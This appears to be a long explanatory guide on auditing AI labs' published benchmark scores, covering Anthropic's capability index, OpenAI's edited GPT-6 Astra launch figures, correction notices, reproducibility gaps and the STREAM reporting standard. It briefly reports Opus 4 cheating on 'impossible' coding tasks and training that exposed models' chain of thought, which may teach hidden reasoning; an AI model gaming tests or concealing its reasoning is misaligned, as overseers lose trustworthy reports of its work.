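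Anthropic ran two useful checks. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the slope ratio held up. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model at first looks like a break in the trend. It reports that the ratio was relatively stable, but nobody outside the company can repeat either check without the scores.

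Even a perfect recomputation wouldn't show what caused the jump. Anthropic attributes it to human research, based on interviews with the people involved, and concedes that this is the evidence it can least substantiate publicly. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

Anthropic also cites a staff survey in which the average reported productivity gain from Mythos Preview was about fourfold. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, because research also depends on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that a fourfold gain would already speed up progress by about 1.75 times.

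If progress grows as productivity raised to a fixed power, Anthropic's estimate implies a power of about 0.19 and Greenblatt's about 0.40. With Greenblatt's figure, a 5.6-fold productivity gain would double the pace of progress. Anthropic doesn't give its own figure alongside the argument, so readers can't tell why the estimates differ so much.

### AECI after Mythos Preview

In the May card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic based the model's score on 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. On this smaller set, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. The 4.2-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 is close to the gap of about 4.5 points implied by the April figures.

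The levels agree less well, because Mythos Preview was at about 161 on the April chart. Correcting the anchor lowers that to about 159.5, and the smaller set of tests, the refit or the reading of the chart could explain the remaining difference. It is therefore unsafe to compare AECI values across cards, but differences between models in the same fit are more dependable.

In July, Anthropic gave Opus 5 a score of 162.1 (interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 a score of 161.3 (interval 157.3 to 165.4), and rightly treated the two as statistically indistinguishable. It left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation as a "non-frontier point", even though it described the model's score as nominally the highest yet and the rule in the April card includes models that set a new high. Including Opus 5 would probably have lowered the later slope, since it scored only 0.8 points above Mythos 5, which was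 released 45 days earlier. The exclusion didn't hide an acceleration, but Anthropic should have stated the new rule.

The August 2026 Risk Report raised a different problem. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an unreleased model called Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, or about 40 days of progress at the old trend. On CoBench, which tests how well a model diagnoses real problems from Anthropic's past work, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

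Mowshowitz suspects that AECI understates Model 2's capabilities because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it a broad range of skills. If so, AECI could miss an improvement concentrated in AI research, the kind most likely to speed up AI development. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in automated research. According to Mowshowitz, the company still judged the effect to be less than a doubling.

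The index values that Anthropic used in the autumn to compare Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5.5 presumably also come from AECI. If the error bars were as wide as in July, the 1.2-point gap is far too small to establish which model is more capable, and the index isn't precise enough to justify two decimal places.

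## How are documents compared with each other and with their earlier versions?

Anthropic's index values changed from card to card because the company refitted the index each time. An ordinary benchmark score shouldn't change after a laboratory publishes it, but the same result sometimes has one value in a system card and another in the launch post, or changes from one day to the next on a single web page. An auditor can find these mismatches from the documents alone, if someone kept the old versions.

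### Listing and matching the claims

The auditor first lists the claims to check, one per row. Each row records the score, the benchmark, the model version, the harness and the document's date. The auditor then looks for the same claim in the system card, the launch post, the risk report and any reports by outside evaluators. For Heron's chemistry test, the list might look like this:

| Document | Date | Model version | Harness | Score |
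|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | 3 March | Release version | No tools | 72.0% |
| Launch post | 3 March | Release version | Web search | 78.4% |
| Outside evaluator's report | 10 March | February checkpoint | No tools | 61.0% |
| Risk report, citing the card | 20 May | Release version | No tools | 74.0% |

Three of the scores differ from the card's, each for a different reason. For the launch post, Heron's makers changed the method by letting the model search the web. The outside evaluator tested a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, so the 11-point gap probably reflects a real change in the model. The risk report restates the card's result for the same model and harness but differs by two points, so one of the two numbers is an error. If the makers had rerun the test, the difference could also be chance.

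Laboratories often don't report the harness or the model version. When they don't, the auditor should record a mismatch between reported numbers as unexplained rather than as an error, and ask the laboratory about it.

Footnotes explain some differences between documents that a reader might otherwise report as mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the 3 September 2026 launch post for the model of that name, includes tables of rivals' scores. On ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, the scores listed under Anthropic's Fable models come from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI used Claude scores from the official settings, while Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 card.

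The harness column matters most for Astra's best-known score. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one. Many outlets compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had printed the mismatched pair in its launch coverage. OpenAI's table also puts 99.9% and 7.8% in one row, with a footnote about Astra's harness but not Sol's.

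### Snapshots, hashes and text comparison

Comparing two versions of a page requires a saved copy of the earlier one. The Internet Archive stores dated copies of web pages, called snapshots, and anyone can ask it to make one. If a score is 4.2% in one snapshot and 2% in the next, the publisher changed it between those dates, perhaps more than once, but the snapshots don't show exactly when. For a PDF, the safest method is to download it on the day of release.

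A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's entire contents. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. If the hashes differ, the files differ, but the hashes can't be used to tell what changed or how much, because adding a single comma produces a completely different code. ConductAtlas, which stores versions of company documents, recorded a hash beginning 0ce49a for the Sonnet 5 card on 8 July 2026 and one beginning 33573a on 14 July.

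Many of these alarms are false. The hash for the web page of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card changed between 30 July and 2 August, but ConductAtlas found that OpenAI had only swapped one of the page's "keep reading" links.

A program can extract the text of two versions of a document, ignore spacing and page breaks, and list the sentences that differ. The auditor can then start with the sentences that contain a digit or a word such as "low" or "all". This works badly on charts stored as images, which the auditor has to compare by eye or digitize. Some comparisons are also hard for others to check. ConductAtlas reports a count of changed sentences in the Sonnet 5 card, but notes on the same page that the two PDFs "cannot be text-compared" and shows no side-by-side text. A reader who wants to confirm its summary has to find both files and repeat the work.

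### The GPT-6 Astra launch post

OpenAI changed several scores in the Astra launch post within hours of publishing it. Forlini (2026) reconstructed the sequence of changes from archived copies for Fortune magazine, in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. All times are US Eastern.

- **Before launch:** OpenAI sent journalists a draft that gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The published score was higher.
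- **3 September, shortly after 2 p.m.:** OpenAI published the post, then withdrew it.
- **2:23 to 3:11 p.m.:** The Internet Archive made five copies, and Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% throughout.
- **3:32 p.m.:** OpenAI announced the post on X, but the link returned an error.
- **5:20 p.m.:** In the sixth copy the hallucination rate was 2%, and four other metrics had changed too.
- **4 September, evening:** When Fortune published its article, the rate was back at 4.2%.

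OpenAI kept editing the post after that. The table tracks each score that Forlini reports as changing after publication, including its value in OpenAI's later copy of the post.

| Benchmark | Model | First copy | Changed to | Later copy | First change favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | Astra |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | Sol |
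| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% | Astra |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | Astra |
| ExploitBench, June to August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | Sol |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | Fable 5.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | Opus 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | Astra |

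Five of the eight scores were the same in the final version as in the first. Of the other three, two scores for Anthropic's models rose by more than a point, and one for OpenAI's Astra rose by 0.2. On the first evening, however, readers saw Astra leading Fable 5.1 in mathematics by almost 20 points, twice the lead in the first copy. Fable 5.1 had also dropped below Sol, OpenAI's older model.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. It first blamed the post's withdrawal on a bug in its publishing system, then on an internet outage, and finally on something it said it couldn't disclose but was unrelated to the scores.

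By the standard error formula, the fall in hallucinations from 4.2% to 2% is within the range expected from chance if the test had fewer than about 475 items, but well outside it if the test had several thousand. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini consulted, complained that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has about a page on hallucinations, doesn't give the number of items.

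A change of method is a more likely explanation for the drops than noise. Sol's rate fell by 2.8 points when Astra's fell by 2.2, which suggests a common cause, such as a different grader or set of questions. Both rates then returned to exactly their old values. A new run would rarely reproduce both to the decimal place, so OpenAI probably restored the earlier results. Separate teams at OpenAI calculate the metrics and pass them to a central team, which may explain how two versions of the same result were circulating.

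The FrontierMath changes are harder to explain. The scores fit a test of 41 questions: Astra's 97.6% is 40 correct answers, and Fable 5.1's score went from 36 to 32, then 34, then back to 36. (Sol's 83.0% in the later copy should be 82.9%, or 34 out of 41; someone probably rounded it to 83% and then added the zero.) On such a short test, a rerun could easily change the score by four questions. But Forlini reports that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from public leaderboards, and copying a score doesn't introduce random variation. If OpenAI copied this one, it must have used different sources or copied the wrong entry.

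OpenAI has given two different explanations for Sol's scores of 5.5% and 11.5% on ExploitBench. This version of the test asks a model to exploit 20 recent flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, in which case 11.5% would overstate the performance available to them. In a footnote to the later copy, OpenAI instead calls the 5.5% "an artifact of the 300-turn limit", which customers using the maximum setting wouldn't face, so 5.5% would understate it. Both explanations could be true if the run that scored 11.5% used the unavailable reasoning level and also wasn't limited to 300 turns, but then OpenAI hasn't published the score that customers should expect. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times Sol's score in the table (5.5%) but only 3.4 times the score in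 the footnote (11.5%).

Reuel and Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. OpenAI openly does something similar, stating in a note under its tables that each score is the maximum at any effort setting. Astra's 0.2-point gain on Terminal-Bench could have come from an extra run. But benchmaxxing doesn't explain why OpenAI gave up the 2% hallucination rate a day later, or why it raised Anthropic's health scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the updates, because test settings often change in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

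The evidence suggests a rushed and badly organised launch more than an attempt to mislead. OpenAI could have avoided most of the suspicion with a changelog, but later copies of the post don't have one.

Forlini's list is probably incomplete. Zeeb (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, copied many of the scores on launch day. On GeneBench Pro, a genetics benchmark, Zeeb lists 37.8% for Astra and 28.7% for Sol, but the later copy of the post lists 37.1% and 32.3%, which nearly halves Astra's lead. This is weak evidence, because Zeeb credits some of Opus 5's scores to Fable 5.1 elsewhere.

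Zeeb's Terminal-Bench scores are more trustworthy because those for Opus 5 (52.3%) and Fable 5 (42.0%) match the results of Anthropic's own tests in its September card. OpenAI's later copy gives Fable 5 its public leaderboard score, 44.5%. OpenAI therefore seems to have switched to a source that favors its rival without mentioning the change. In a Lithuanian copy of the post, apparently later still, OpenAI also raised Fable 5's FrontierMath score from 87.8% to 90.2%, a difference of one correct answer, without explanation.

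### The replaced Sonnet 5 chart

Anthropic also replaced a result after a launch, but it added a note. Its launch post for Claude Sonnet 5 included a chart of cost against scores on BrowseComp, the web research benchmark, in which Sonnet 5 trailed the more expensive Opus 4.8. Anthropic later replaced it with a chart in which Sonnet 5 did better and the cost axis ran to about $50 instead of $10.

According to Anthropic's changelog, as summarised in Schmalbach's *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, Anthropic changed the chart because the first version used a simpler method than the company's standard one for search tests and underestimated the model. The new chart used the same setup as the system card: a 10-million-token budget, automatic summaries of earlier work when the model runs out of room, and the ability to call tools from code. Anthropic also revised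 the text around the chart.

Schmalbach, a software developer, accepts that the new method may be better but objects that the old chart disappeared. He wants Anthropic to publish both charts, the data behind each, the exact differences in method and a dated note. Without them, readers have to compare screenshots.

The replacement looks like a legitimate change of method, since it made the launch post consistent with the card. Schmalbach's claim that Anthropic "tampered" with the evidence is too strong, because Anthropic announced and explained the change. His request is still reasonable, because a developer who plans to spend a few dollars per task needs to know whether Sonnet 5 improved at that price or only at prices the first chart didn't cover. Both data tables would answer that question, but the new chart alone can't show how much of the improvement came from the change of method.

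### Corrections in other documents

Some corrections first appear in a document about a different model. Anthropic's original card for Opus 4 gave the model's cheating rate on "impossible" coding tasks as 5%. Anthropic published the correct rate, 19%, on 5 August 2025 in an addendum about its next model, Opus 4.1, but did not correct the original card until 2 September. Anyone who compared the two documents during those four weeks could have found the error.

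Even then, the correction didn't reach every number that depended on the old one. Besides the outdated caption under the table, the card reports an average 67% drop in this kind of cheating from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4. A simple average of the table's six columns gives a drop of about 61% with the corrected rates and about 68% with the original ones, so Anthropic probably never recalculated the 67% figure. An auditor who finds a corrected score should therefore check every average, ratio and ranking that used it.

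Outside evaluators revise their reports too. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic summarised an earlier version of Eleos AI Research's report on the model's welfare. Anthropic updated two sections of the card the next day. The changelog lists the sections but doesn't give the old findings, so a reader needs a copy saved on 7 April to see what changed. When a card summarises someone else's report, the auditor should check the summary against the report and note which version the card summarises.

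Comparing two versions of one document can also be misleading. The Opus 4.6 card misquoted a promise from the Opus 4.5 card by leaving out the word "frontier", which Anthropic later restored. A reader who compared only the two versions of the 4.6 card might have concluded that Anthropic had narrowed the promise. The 4.6 card's changelog gives both wordings and names the 4.5 card as the source, so readers can check them against the original.

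The most serious of these cases concerns how Anthropic trained its models. A model's chain of thought is the text in which it reasons before answering. Developers often avoid rewarding or penalising this text in training, because doing so might teach the model to hide its real reasoning. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic disclosed an error that had exposed a tiny share of the model's reasoning to the training reward. Two months later, in the risk update for Mythos Preview, it reported a separate error that had exposed about 8% of that model's reasoning and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes both errors.

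Anthropic learned more about how Opus 4.6 had been trained between the two documents, though the training itself had not changed. The changelog of the Opus 4.6 card ends in March, before the second disclosure, so anyone who relies on that card will underestimate the problem. Similarly, Anthropic clarified only in a later risk report that training had exposed Opus 4's reasoning. Redwood Research credits Anthropic with reporting the errors openly and notes that Anthropic's risk reports don't rely much on the chain of thought. Researchers who do rely on it now have less reason to trust it in these models. A list of scores alone would have missed this correction, so an auditor should also list important claims made in words.

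### What a correction notice should contain

When a laboratory discloses a correction, people who quoted the old number can find out that it is out of date. If the laboratory changes the number without saying so, two careful readers can get different numbers from the same page, and each may think the other made a mistake. For example, a blogger who copied Astra's hallucination rate at 5:20 p.m. on launch day now appears to have invented it, because the page no longer shows that rate.

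A notice can also be too vague to help. The corrections in this section vary widely in how much they tell the reader:

| Change | Notice | Old value or wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp scores, Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes | Better detection of cheating |
| MMMU-Pro score, Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes | None |
| "Impossible tasks", Opus 4 | Yes | Yes | Larger sample, and an unspecified error |
| Eleos findings, Mythos Preview | Yes | No | Newer version of the report |
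| BrowseComp chart, Sonnet 5 | Yes | No | Changed method |
| Hallucination rate, Astra | No | No | General comments to a journalist |

The BrowseComp notice for Opus 4.6 is the best of these. Anthropic gave the old and new scores, the figures and section affected, the reason for the change, and which answers it had regraded or rerun. It also admitted that it had rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so readers know that the other points on that chart may still reflect cheating.

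OpenAI's notices have been shorter. The GPT-5.5 card has a one-line notice that OpenAI added information about safeguards on 24 April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, begins with a changelog, which is an improvement, although the Astra changes were in a launch post, not a card.

A good notice gives the date, the place, the old and new values, and the cause. It should make clear whether the laboratory reran the test, regraded the answers or only fixed a typing mistake. It should also cover any other numbers or conclusions that depended on the old value, and link to the previous version. The laboratory should repeat the notice in every document that contains the number. For the mistake in Heron's risk report, five or six sentences would be enough:

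> On 20 June, we changed Heron's chemistry score on page 12 from 74.0% to 72.0%. A reader noticed that it didn't match the system card. We had copied the score from a draft and did not rerun the test. We also corrected the chart on page 14, which used the same number. Our conclusion about chemical weapons stays the same. The previous version of this report is available here.

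## Can outsiders rerun the tests and get the same numbers?

Comparing documents can show that a laboratory has published two scores for one test, but someone has to rerun the test to find out which score another tester would get. A faithful rerun requires the same model version, items, harness, settings and grader, and enough money for the computing, and outsiders rarely have all of these.

### What a rerun needs

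Outsiders may not have access to the model that the laboratory tested. In 2025, Meta denied reports that its published Llama 4 scores came from an internal version instead of the released one. Forlini notes that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. A released model can also become unavailable. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June 2026 after a US export control order, and outsiders could not rerun any of the tests in their card until the company restored them.

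Test makers often keep the problems secret so that they don't end up in training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which documents a benchmark of very hard mathematics, reports that 12 of the 338 problems are public. Anyone can test a model on those 12, but a score on so few problems has a standard error of up to 14 percentage points.

The choice of harness can affect a score more than the choice of model. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks using real-world PDF files, Fable 5 passed 29.8% under strict marking. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. Settings such as effort level also affect scores. OpenAI's launch tables give the best score at any effort level, so a tester who picks one level will usually get a lower score. The grader's rules can move a score by 15 points, as on the virology test, where o3 fell from 59% to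 44%.

Cost is another obstacle. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that running Fable 5 through Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, cost about $2,200. Anthropic usually averages five trials, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), so copying its procedure would cost about $11,000 for that benchmark alone. Outsiders may also lack access to the setup a developer used. In 2025, OpenAI's announcement of o3-mini gave two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%, while Epoch AI got 11%. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a commenter with access to Epoch's results attributed the higher score to some mix of extra computing, tools and harness that the public couldn't use.

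### What testers leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how often published results include enough detail for a rerun. The researchers collected 101,955 results (101,843 in the abstract) for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organizations. Most came from a shared repository of test results, which includes public leaderboards and the output of common testing software. The researchers matched different names for the same model or benchmark, added descriptions of the benchmarks, and computed four signals for readers.

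| Signal | What it measures | GPT-5 | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record has the temperature and token limit, plus the test plan and limits for agents | 202 of 213 results lack something | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack something |
| Completeness | Share of 28 documentation fields filled in | 93% on 64 benchmarks, 11% on the rest | Median of 10.7% per benchmark |
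| Provenance | Who reported the score | 27 results from OpenAI, 186 from others | 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs have one reporting party |
| Comparability | Whether scores differ by more than 5% | MATH-500 runs from 84.7% to 98.9% | 94 of 181 comparable groups differ |

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The token limit caps how much the model can write, so a reasoning model may run out of tokens before it finishes a problem.

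Three organizations reported MATH-500 scores for GPT-5 that differ by as much as 14.2 points, or about 71 of the 500 questions. The gap is more than eight times the combined standard error, so it isn't chance. Reuel and colleagues think differences in setup are the likely cause, but the records don't show which setting was responsible. Their paper also gives two different MATH-500 scores for GPT-5 from Artificial Analysis, 98.9% and 99.4%, perhaps for different effort levels.

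Laboratories recorded fewer of their test settings than outside testers did. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both groups had reported, the laboratories' records included none of the basic settings, while the outside testers' records included 16.6% of them.

The totals cover only what was recorded in the repository, so a blank field may only mean that nobody copied the setting across. Every record of an agent test lacks the plan and limits, which suggests a gap in data collection as well as in reporting. Epoch AI, for instance, publishes its full FrontierMath prompt and a limit of 1,000,000 tokens. The testing company Vals AI lists a temperature and a token limit on its model pages.

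A few of the disagreements may also come from comparing different tests or different models, because the program that matched names made mistakes. In a hand check of 200 names of each type, it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and only 77.4% of benchmarks. (None of those percentages is possible with exactly 200 names, so the researchers must have dropped or weighted some.) On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, for example, Llama 3.2 has a score of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and the scores are so far apart that they seem to belong to two different sizes listed under one name.

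The 5% threshold also doesn't account for sample size. On a 500-question test like Heron's, two runs could differ by five points by chance. A record can also pass the reproducibility check even if it omits the effort level, which matters far more than temperature on some tests.

### Two correct scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra's two scores on it, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a stronger one, are both right. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks the results down by effort:

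| Effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness and by about 3 with the other. The table also helps explain a change in OpenAI's launch post. The draft gave 98.6%, which matches Astra's score at maximum effort. Forlini found 99.99% in the published post, close to the 99.9% that ARC Prize measured at high effort, so OpenAI may just have switched to the best result.

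The harnesses differ mostly in memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

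OpenAI prefers the higher score, but its explanation is sound, and ARC Prize now reports both conditions. The standard harness compares models from different companies through the same simple interface. The other harness measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it, which is closer to what a paying developer gets.

Outsiders can rerun the public games but not the semi-private ones behind these scores. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so there is no direct measure of how much scores vary between runs. Its policy caps a run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in the table cost more than $17,000.

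### Which model answered?

Testers of Claude Fable 5 disagreed about which model's answers to count. Anthropic's safeguards flag many requests about biology, chemistry and computer security. Flagged requests sent through the developer API are refused unless the tester turns on a fallback that sends them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Claude Code switched models automatically, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that testers had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered.

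A tester can count the fallback answers, mark them as failures, or leave those items out. Vals AI published the first two versions, for Fable 5 in June and for its successor in September:

| Test | Model | Fallback answers counted | Marked as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
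| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second when Opus 4.8's answers counted toward its score and 94th when they didn't. The difference was about 75 of the 198 questions, or four in ten of the correct answers behind Fable 5's 93.18%. The overall index hardly changed, so anyone who read only the headline number would have missed this.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 195 of the 262 SRE Bench tasks were fallback-assisted. The overall score of 23% corresponds to 60 solved tasks, and the 11% solved without help corresponds to 28. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%. That figure may overstate the model's ability, since the unflagged tasks could be easier, but all three percentages are defensible summaries of the same run.

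Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers toward Fable 5's score. Fable 5 got 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, with 9% of the questions going to Opus 4.8, which scored a little under 46% on the whole exam. If Opus did about as well on the questions passed to it, marking all of its answers as failures would lower Fable's score by about four points and leave it narrowly ahead of Opus.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those that Opus took over, for a combined 22.0%. With the reported 35% of tasks flagged, a plain average over all tasks would be 21.0%, so the combined figure must have been calculated with some other weighting or count of the tasks.

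ARC Prize refused to run its private games because Anthropic required prompts to be kept for 30 days, and ARC Prize doesn't allow them to be kept. The two presumably settled this later, since ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 97.72% for Fable 5.2 in November.

The right rule depends on the reader, since the blended score suits a company that has the fallback switched on, but not a researcher tracking what Fable itself can do. Even a tester who copies the rule exactly may get a different number next month, because Anthropic can retune the safeguards without changing the model. For Fable 5.1, Vals AI also added the stronger Opus 5 as a fallback, so part of any rise in the blended scores could come from Opus 5.

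### When the benchmark changes

A score can also change when someone corrects the test's problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set.

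Repairs on this scale can change a score substantially. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, and removed another 7. Suppose Heron had solved 20 of the original 50, none of them faulty, for a score of 40%. If it can also solve the 12 corrected problems, the same model now scores 32 out of 43, or 74%.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models. The order of the models stayed broadly the same, according to posts by Epoch AI collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. But anyone who compares a spring score with an autumn one could mistake the effect of corrections to the answer key for an improvement in mathematical ability.

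Composite scores change for similar reasons. Fable 5 scored 75.15% on the Vals Index at launch, but Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) now lists its overall accuracy as 66.54%. Vals AI has probably changed the tests in the index, since a fixed model would not lose about nine points on the same tests.

### The Simula analysis

Researchers at Simula examined how much outsiders could verify of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but didn't test the models. They concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal harnesses, proprietary scoring methods, very large computing budgets, or configurations that the public API doesn't offer.

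Simula's summary doesn't name any benchmarks, but the card has plausible candidates. One is GDP.pdf with the internal harness. Another is ProgramBench, where Anthropic reported 84% to 93% for Mythos 5. Fable's safeguards block those tasks, and only vetted users can access Mythos.

Simula rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for disclosing contamination and comparisons with rivals, but criticised it for no longer giving some details about contaminated training data.

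Simula objected to a safeguard that weakened the model on advanced tasks without users' knowledge. This was a serious problem for replication because testers would have unknowingly measured the weakened model. Anthropic has since replaced the safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model and revised the card, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that users now get a notification.

Simula's four obstacles are not equally serious. A well-funded institute could pay for a rerun that needs a large computing budget, but no outsider can do the same rerun if the harness is unreleased. Either obstacle means that readers have to take Anthropic's word for a score, though neither makes the score wrong.

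### How to judge a gap

When a rerun gives a different number, the tester should first compare the gap with sampling error. If the gap is less than about twice the combined standard error of the two scores, chance could explain it, and there is no need to look for a mistake. If it is larger, the tester should list every known difference in model version, items, harness, settings and grading, and check whether any of them has changed scores by that much on a similar test. The test needs to be similar because the same difference can affect some tests much more than others. For example, removing a model's memory severely hurts its performance in a long game but should make little difference to a multiple-choice question that it answers in one go.

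| Gap | Size | Chance could explain | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Anthropic's 94% and Vals AI's 93.2% for Fable 5 | 0.8 points | Up to about 5 points | None needed |
| MATH-500, two scores for GPT-5 | 14.2 points | Up to about 3 points | Unrecorded settings or version |
| SRE Bench, two scores for Fable 5.1 | 12.2 points | Nothing, as both come from one run | Scoring rule |
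| ARC-AGI-3, two scores for Astra | 37.2 points | Unknown, with one run each | Harness |

Matching scores also call for some caution. The GPQA Diamond scores match almost perfectly, but Opus 4.8 gave four in ten of the correct answers in the rerun. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two tests of GPT-5 Pro, one in the web app and one in Epoch's own harness. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each test, but only four of the problems were the same.

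Heron's system card lists a score of 72.0%, but an outside evaluator got 61.0%. The gap is nearly four times the combined standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator tested a February checkpoint, so the next step is to rerun the test on the released model, keeping the items, harness, effort and grading the same. If the score is still 61%, the card's number is probably wrong, and the evaluator should ask for the item-level results.

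## What must a report state for its numbers to be checkable?

When an evaluator reruns a laboratory's test and gets a different score, they can look for the cause only if the laboratory described the test in enough detail. Several groups have listed the details a laboratory should report. The most specific list is STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

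### How STREAM works

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, released by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues in August 2025, sets out 28 criteria for reporting a benchmark in a system card. The group included people from METR and SecureBio, which both test AI models. The standard cites CONSORT, a checklist for reports of clinical trials, as a precedent.

Three of the researchers separately expanded an earlier checklist by a colleague, Luca Righetti, then combined their drafts. They revised the combined draft after comments from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society. Five people scored two real cards with a near-final version, which helped the group find criteria that readers interpreted differently.

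| Category | Criteria | Example of what the card must give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The score that would suggest the model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of items |
| Model elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | 3 | The model version, prompts, tools and token limits |
| Model performance | 3 | An error bar and the number of runs |
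| Baseline performance | 5 | The number and qualifications of the human experts |
| Results interpretation | 5 | How long staff had to consider the results before release |

A test doesn't normally have to meet all 28 criteria. Three apply only to answers graded by people, and three only to answers graded by a model. Which baseline criteria apply depends on whether the laboratory has human scores for comparison. With a human baseline, an open-ended test with one kind of grader has to meet 23 criteria, and a multiple-choice test has to meet 20 because the grading criteria don't apply.

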